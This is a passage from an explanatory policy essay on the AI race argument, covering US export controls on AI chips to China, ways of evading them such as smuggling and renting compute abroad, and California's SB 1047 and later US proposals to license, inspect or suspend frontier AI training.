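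To test common danger, this game would have needed both players to start with something valuable that a disaster could destroy, as they did in the last version of the two-developer game. Making the setback hit both players would not have been enough, because the loser has only a few points to lose and the player who considers one unsafe move still expects 99 points instead of 59.

The experiment bears on whether restraint is likely to be mutual. People tended to answer unsafe play with unsafe play, and an agreement that relies on retaliation needs participants who respond this way. But the players saw each other's choice after every round, so the results don't show how people act when progress is hidden. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or call in an inspector. Every player had a rival, and without a comparison group playing alone, the experiment cannot show how much of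 the unsafe play was due to competition.

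## Access to chips: the US export controls on China

Export controls slow a rival, whereas the models and the experiment concern parties that slow themselves down. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China, and for most of that time officials have refused applications by default. A government that believed the race argument should want to keep such a rule, since most of the burden falls on the rival, but the US government has loosened it more than once.

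### Which chips need a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. It ranks chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers processed

Calculating with longer numbers takes more work, so multiplying by their length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts.

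Nvidia rates its H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, performs 148 trillion, so its TPP is 2,368. A second measure, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Both chips have an area of about 814 mm², so the H100 has a density of 19.4 and the H20 has 2.9.

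Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the thresholds BIS set in October 2023. The main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower category covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

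The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the main category. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside both categories, with a TPP 32 points below 2,400 and a density just under 3.2. But TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company serves a finished model to users, so the H20 was more useful than its TPP suggests.

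### Foreign-made chips and the machines that make them

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers an item made abroad if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), a sale anywhere in the world needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Alibaba therefore cannot avoid the control by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

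Controls on chips would soon achieve little if China could buy the machines to make its own. BIS restricted those machines too in October 2022 and lengthened the list a year later, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The United States needs both countries' cooperation because they are home to two leading toolmakers, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. At the same time, it added 140 organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to Friedman and O'Casey's *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

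### Tightened, loosened and tightened again

BIS justified the controls in 2022 and 2023 by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. The aims did not include slowing AI development for safety reasons.

The first version restricted only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection speed from the test and added performance density, to stop buyers from getting around the limit with many small chips. Nvidia then brought out the H20.

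In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended export licensing to most of the world. Its stated goal was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). The rule also controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Eighteen allies could buy chips without limit, and China and other embargoed countries could expect refusal. Every other country got a default allowance of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

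Policy on the H20 changed twice in 2025. In April the administration required a licence to export it to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the administration said it would grant licences, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to a trade deal on rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China.

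Then came the H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100 and much faster memory. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that the decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The conditions were strict:

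- Sales to China could not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped for use in the United States.
- They could not delay US orders or use up factory capacity that US customers needed.
- An independent US laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely.

By default, officials would still refuse a Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre outside China. Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The reasoning is that Chinese developers who build on American chips will depend on American suppliers.

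Few chips reached China at first. Testimony in July 2026 described H200 exports as "minimal", and in August Nvidia reported almost no revenue from Chinese data centres. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which had restricted imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, all from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

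Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with sales of $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold or the stock was smaller than reported.

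The day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS had issued a rule on renting chips abroad, its broadest new restriction since 2023. Politics strongly influenced the timing. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and he returned within 11 days. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes the Commerce Department as "scrambling" to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, wrote the rule.

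### Smuggling, renting, stockpiling and building

The simplest way round the controls is to smuggle chips. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that diversion to China is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with diverting $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and the charges are only allegations, but the sum slightly exceeds Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its best quarter of 2026. The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes indirect evidence from a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers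 trained these models on Blackwell chips. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and the United States has never allowed its sale to China. Such patterns could not show whether a developer smuggled the chips or rented them.

Renting seems to have been the larger channel. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began serving Chinese customers. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If the rental trade was worth roughly that much to Nvidia, it was about five times the licensed sales to China at their best quarterly rate. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone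 back in China".

Export rules can't stop Chinese companies from using chips that are already in China. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. When companies expect a new restriction, they have a reason to buy chips before it takes effect.

China also makes its own chips. A former US congressman writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He argues against further controls and gives no source for these figures. They also don't account for how powerful each chip is, so they can't be used to work out how much of the missing Nvidia compute Huawei has replaced.

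### Checking who uses a chip

The November rule makes data centres and their suppliers check their customers. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Sites that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that starts providing such access after it has received its chips also needs permission, and those already providing it have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

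Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for ordinary business and small experiments but would need a licence to rent enough for a frontier training run. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or posts. It also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company that meets reporting duties.

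The legal basis for restricting the rental of computing capacity is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that export law did not cover this service, and had backed a bill to give it the power to regulate it. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred such rentals. A data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice might challenge the new interpretation in court.

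### Checking where a chip is

Location checks are meant to detect smuggled chips. In the method CSET prefers, a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can make the chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but not closer, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's position. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another device answer for it, or disconnect the chip.

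CSET judges that such a system would have a significant but feasible cost, produce leads for inspectors and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. Because the system checks only a chip's location, a chip that is in Malaysia, as documented, passes even if the person using it is in Beijing. Enforcement therefore requires both location checks and customer checks.

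The industry's objections to chip tracking have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill that would require tracking, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software.

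Congress may go further. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. A fourth bill, on remote access, has passed the House, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

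| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-access rule | Requires licences and customer checks when data centres abroad serve Chinese companies on a large scale | In force since 19 November |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress more say over exports | Cleared for the defence bill |
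| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, then applies US controls to their companies | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access | Passed the House |

The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose its requirement and lets the department choose the method. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. A smuggler who knew the schedule could therefore bring the chips back for the inspection.

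### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Neither figure measures the effect of the export controls.

Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, and neither group comes from a single country. The institute tested Chinese models, but only two, and in one field. Both figures also describe models that outsiders can examine, while the most capable systems on either side may still be deployed only internally.

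Even a perfect measure of the gap between American and Chinese models would not show how much of it the export controls caused. Chinese developers might trail without any controls, for lack of money or experience. Under the controls, they have used smuggled, rented and older American chips, so today's gap reflects incomplete restrictions. They can also learn from published research and train on the outputs of American models, which narrows the gap whatever chips they have. Suppose that training compute at the frontier grows fivefold every year. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would then reach any given level of compute about 17 months after them. If its models were only four months behind, it would be making up most of the shortfall in other ways, and the controls could be limiting its compute with little visible effect on its models.

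Isolating the effect of the export controls would require knowing how much compute Chinese developers would have had without them. Several inputs to that estimate are unknown, including the volume of smuggling. A chip shortage may also have effects that don't show in the quality of the best model, such as limiting how many users a company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

### Why the government loosened a rule that hurt its rival

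If premise 3 of the race argument is right about how bad it is to come second, a state should be glad to hold its rival back. In the H20 and H200 decisions, other interests outweighed that one. Nvidia wanted the sales, and China had once provided 13% of its revenue. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5 million lobbying against his 2025 bill to give American buyers priority in buying AI chips. China also had leverage, because it controls exports of minerals that American industry needs. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China was again threatening countermeasures in November 2026, when its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was about to expire.

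Supporters of the sales argue that the US can sell the H200 and still stay ahead in the race. The chip is two generations behind Nvidia's best, and they think China is easier to stay ahead of if it relies on American hardware than if it has its own. Trump has applied the same reasoning to Blackwell. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he suggested selling it in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced chip. But Beijing turned away most of the H200s, which suggests that it does not intend to become dependent on American hardware.

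The claim that lost exports deprive American companies of research money was also weak in 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the November rule would not reduce total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. That could change if supply catches up with demand.

The episode weakens the race argument against domestic regulation. A government willing to sell a rival powerful chips in return for revenue and a trade truce accepts some loss of position in the race, so it would have to explain why it could not also accept a few months of safety testing.

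### More time for caution, or a faster race

The argument that chip controls help safety is that a country with a bigger lead can slow down and still stay ahead. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, which is how much each side minds the other winning. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. If export controls raise the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, the safety level rises to 0.67.

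Critics reply that the controls also raise enmity. If enmity rises to 0.9 in this example, safety falls to 0.44, lower than before the controls. The controls make the leader safer only if enmity stays below 0.8. Nobody can measure enmity between states, but the mineral bans and threatened countermeasures are evidence that chip controls add to it. So far, though, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after BIS announced the November rule and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI.

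The second objection is that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. The Townhall column compares them to the strict export rules that Congress put on satellites in 1998, after which foreign companies built satellites without American parts and marketed them that way. If the same happens with chips, the United States will lose its influence over Chinese AI at the point where compute is easiest to regulate. The comparison is imperfect because the machines for making advanced chips are also under export controls and come from very few companies. Beijing also kept out the H200 when Washington was willing to sell it, so selling more may not slow Chinese chipmaking. Critics can answer that Beijing learned this caution from the four years of controls since 2022, and that nobody can test what it would have done without them.

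Even if the controls widen the lead, someone has to decide to use the extra time for safety. A Chinese delay does little to help an American developer slow down when American competitors are close behind, because it would still lose customers. A common rule for all US developers could turn the delay into time for testing, though the length of the lead would limit how long the rule could delay them. If the real gap were four months, a four-month pause would use up all of it, unless Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer new American models to learn from.

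## Licensing training runs: California's SB 1047 and later proposals

Chip controls determine who can obtain large amounts of compute, while a training licence would govern what the owner may do with it. A licence would slow a government's own companies rather than a rival's, so the race argument applies to it more directly than to export controls. Neither Congress nor any US state has passed a law that requires one. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Most federal bills since then would let companies start training without permission and give the government ways to inspect or stop the work later.

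### What a licence would involve

A company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in a country that requires a licence would first have to tell the regulator how much compute it planned to use, where the chips were and what it expected the model to be able to do. It would also have to assess the risks of a model that did not exist yet, probably by testing its previous model and small trial versions of the new one and extrapolating from the results.

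The regulator would want to see good security before the run began, because a model can be worth stealing before it is fully trained. The licence would then set conditions for continuing. For instance, the company might have to test a saved copy of the model every few days and pause training if it could help someone make a biological weapon. The regulator would also need the power to stop a run that broke the conditions.

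A company waiting for a license would probably use its chips for other work, so its main loss would be a later release. If the chips sat idle instead, 100,000 of them would cost $4.8 million a day at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. If every application takes 30 days, domestic companies keep their positions relative to one another, but each loses 30 days relative to foreign rivals.

Licensing also makes a difference when nobody knows whether a model will be dangerous, because the training run can't start until the developer has satisfied the regulator. If the government can only intervene, the run goes ahead until an official finds a reason to stop it.

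### The 2023 case and the objections

Anderljung and colleagues made an early, cautious case for this kind of power. They expected voluntary standards to fall short without government enforcement. They considered creating an authority that could punish violations, and also licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models.

Because dangers can appear unexpectedly, "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defines frontier models as those that could be dangerous, including models whose dangers nobody has confirmed. It also suggests that developers should avoid large jumps in capability between generations. A regulator who first sees a model at release can't enforce this, because the model has already been trained.

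Critics of licensing fear that it would protect the companies that already dominate the industry. Seven of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023. The cost of an application would be roughly fixed, so large companies could absorb it more easily. A $5 million application would add less than 4% to the cost of a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, but would more than double the cost of a $4 million run. Having fewer competitors might also reduce racing, as it often does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but the remaining companies would have more influence over their regulator.

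The lack of an agreed safety standard is a harder problem. Licensing officials need a test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described practices such as pre-training risk assessment as nascent. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) was still asking who would set the criteria for using a model in AI research and who would decide whether it was safe enough. He also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. An agency that can't judge an application will either approve it without real scrutiny, which makes the licence worthless, or delay it, which strengthens the race argument.

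### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as any version of a covered model fine-tuned (trained further) at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill would have applied to every AI company doing business in California, wherever it was based.

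Before training began, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by autonomous systems, if the attacks or crimes caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

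Unlike a licensing law, SB 1047 would not have made developers ask for permission to train a model. A company could have started training the same day it finished its protocol, so the bill would have delayed a run only for as long as the developer needed to prepare. An early version would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state government and punished false statements as perjury. Wiener removed both provisions in August after advice from industry, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care".

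The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. After the amendments, the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. An override needed two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto by the 30 November deadline.

Much of the dispute was about competition. Opponents said that the bill would concentrate power in the largest AI companies. Supporters answered that it left small companies alone, since few of them could spend $100 million on one model. OpenAI opposed the bill, although it was one of the large companies that would have gained if the opponents' argument was right. Its chief strategy officer warned Wiener that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. But a company that moved away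 would still have had to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was also building large models, supported the bill.

AI researchers split as well. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, opposed it. So did Andrew Ng, who preferred rules on particular harms such as deepfake pornography. Developers of open-weight models worried about the shutdown duty, because they cannot switch off other people's copies. Wiener narrowed the duty in response.

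Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He complained that it selected models by size, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He also thought it could create a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous, and he wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

The objection that SB 1047 ignored the setting in which a model is used is weak for the harms the bill covered, since a model that can help design a weapon is dangerous even as an ordinary chatbot. The objection that smaller models can also be dangerous was stronger, as OpenAI's o1-mini had shown earlier that month, but it was a reason to extend the bill to some smaller models, not to exempt large ones. In 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which relies on disclosure. Because SB 1047 never took effect, nobody knows whether developers would have left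 the state or how much the duties would have slowed them.

### How a compute threshold works and ages

An H100 running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. With 100,000 of them, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 100,000) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and a regulator can compare that figure with the number of chips in the data center. Lawmakers who want to act before training keep basing their proposals on compute because there is no finished model to test at that stage.

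The threshold stays fixed while developers learn to get more capability from each operation. The table shows the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if the requirement falls by a factor of three or six every year. The numbers in brackets show how many chips would be needed to finish in the same 29 days.

| Years from now | Threefold fall per year | Sixfold fall per year |
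|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP (100,000 chips) | 10^26 FLOP (100,000 chips) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 (33,000) | 1.7 × 10^25 (17,000) |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 (11,000) | 2.8 × 10^24 (2,800) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 (3,700) | 4.6 × 10^23 (460) |

Both rates are assumptions, but even the slower one would put models with the capability outside the law within a year. At the faster rate, training such a model would take about $4 million in rented compute after two years, and it would fall below even the EU's threshold of 10^25, a tenth of California's. Because chips also become cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to more companies every year, while more models with a given dangerous skill fall below it.

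Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on the danger. If the worry is a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold should fall along with the compute that the skill requires. The regulator would then soon be licensing $4 million training runs, and could not reasonably require an application that costs $5 million. If the worry is capabilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the frontier, because only the newest models are likely to have them. People who favour a rising threshold have to assume that by the time an old capability becomes cheap, someone has prepared for it, for instance by requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders.

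SB 1047's $100 million cost condition accounted for falling chip prices. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, so at less than $1.44 per chip-hour it would cost under $100 million and the bill would not cover it. This would have kept the law from extending to smaller companies as hardware improved. However, the condition did not account for better algorithms, and it would have exempted some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP regardless of their capabilities.

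### Compute after pretraining

A threshold also needs a rule about which operations to count. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and another 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. If the law counts only pretraining, the model is exempt. If it counts both, the model crosses the 10^26 threshold three-quarters of the way through reinforcement learning. A licensing law would have to interrupt training at that point or require developers to apply for a license once they expected to cross the threshold.

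The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. This fixes part of the problem, but the definition still leaves out the compute that a finished model uses to answer a user's question. It also does not mention the compute behind a "teacher" model, a large model whose outputs a developer uses to train a small one. The small model may gain much of the large one's ability with far less compute.

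The bill lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover dangerous models that fall below it as training gets cheaper. Its tests of company size do not solve this, because even the largest developers' duties mainly concern models above the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues proposed a more flexible approach. The regulator would start with very large amounts of compute as a rough guide to which training runs to cover, and later add runs that resemble those already known to produce dangerous skills, even if the new models are not state of the art. This would be harder to administer than a fixed threshold, because the regulator would have to learn from each generation of models.

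### From permission to inspection

In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that an independent body should license developers of advanced general-purpose models. On 29 September 2025 they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which moves the check from training to release. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and companies that did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day (LegisLetter, *S. 2938*). Developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold would have to submit them before putting them on the market (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later the senators were still pressing for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on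 Capitol Hill*).

The FRONTIER Act has broader powers. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to two House committees. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill combines a compute threshold with company size, and each tier of developer also has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

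| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years | Give a licensed verifier access to its records at any time |

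The revenue tests leave a gap. A company could spend billions on a model, sell nothing and remain in the lowest tier.

This bill would require licences for private verification organisations, not for developers. These organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No accepted method exists for this comparison, so each organisation would propose its own, and a new under secretary of commerce would approve or reject it. The developer would hire the verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. Lorica compares private testing firms to the credit-rating agencies that took money from banks and gave high grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry and allowing the under secretary to revoke their licences, but it also protects them from most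 lawsuits.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend any frontier developer's training, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue one without warning if there were no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

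By default, the order also covers later models that the developer trains largely on the restricted model's outputs, so the developer could not evade the order by transferring the model's abilities to a new model.

The FRONTIER Act spares developers the routine wait that a licence imposes, but the government may act too late. It would have to find an imminent danger during training, when evidence about the model is weakest. A licensing delay also applies to every domestic developer, while an emergency order stops one and leaves its rivals free to continue, perhaps with models that are just as dangerous. The company under the order would have a strong reason to fight it. To avoid giving that company's rivals an advantage, the Secretary would need enough evidence to issue orders against them too.

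The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would make developers maintain ways to suspend or shut down advanced systems. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says that this could include cutting off users. Crowell & Moring says that the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a system caused certain catastrophic incidents. Some of the harm would already have happened before such an order, and an order to the developer would not shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people were running.

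Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes talks in September 2026 between Senate Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar about letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test models. Negotiators were also considering giving the federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a release. Thune said Congress could set such limits without harming America's position in the AI race. That is possible if the checks are short or developers can do them while preparing a release, because premise 1 of the race argument then fails.

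### When AI systems do the research

Some proposals single out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design more capable AI systems. A developer that automated much of its research might build several newer models before a regulator finished reviewing one.

A proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models. Something close to licensing could follow the pause, depending on what that process required. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the proposal, defines superintelligence partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Crowell & Moring report that the bill Sanders and Casar introduced later in September lists other criteria, including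 the ability to accelerate AI research. If that ability alone were enough for a system to count as superintelligence, the ban might cover coding agents that developers already use.

Representative Ro Khanna plans a separate bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist and impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban recursive self-improvement outright.

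Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, doubts that such bans can be enforced without a clear definition. He distinguishes a limited improvement from one that improves the process of making further improvements. The distinction is hard to apply in practice, because an agent that speeds up a piece of training software makes a limited improvement but may also make every later experiment run faster. He asks whether a ban would cover that agent, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results.

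He considers it more practical to require developers to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. He is less convinced by proposals that a model should spend three to nine months in public use first, because the public would not give it access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. That delay could also use up an American developer's whole lead over its Chinese rivals.

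A law could avoid some of the difficulty by limiting something an auditor can count, such as the amount of compute an AI system can direct without a person's approval. Developers could keep records of this, but the rule would achieve little if employees approved every request without reviewing it. It would also not reassure an American developer about a laboratory in China whose records no American could inspect.

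### After the November 2026 elections

None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both houses. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and wants AI development to slow down, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives.

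Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so if all Democrats voted together, they would need four Republicans to join them. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes but doubts that a strong one could survive a veto.

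President Trump has given little reason to think he would sign. His June 2026 executive order on testing disclaims any licensing requirement, and in September he called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. In the same post, quoted by Solender, he wrote that Xi Jinping had announced China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI". That claim about China is premise 2 of the race argument. If it is true and the danger is a hoax, a government has no reason to slow down.

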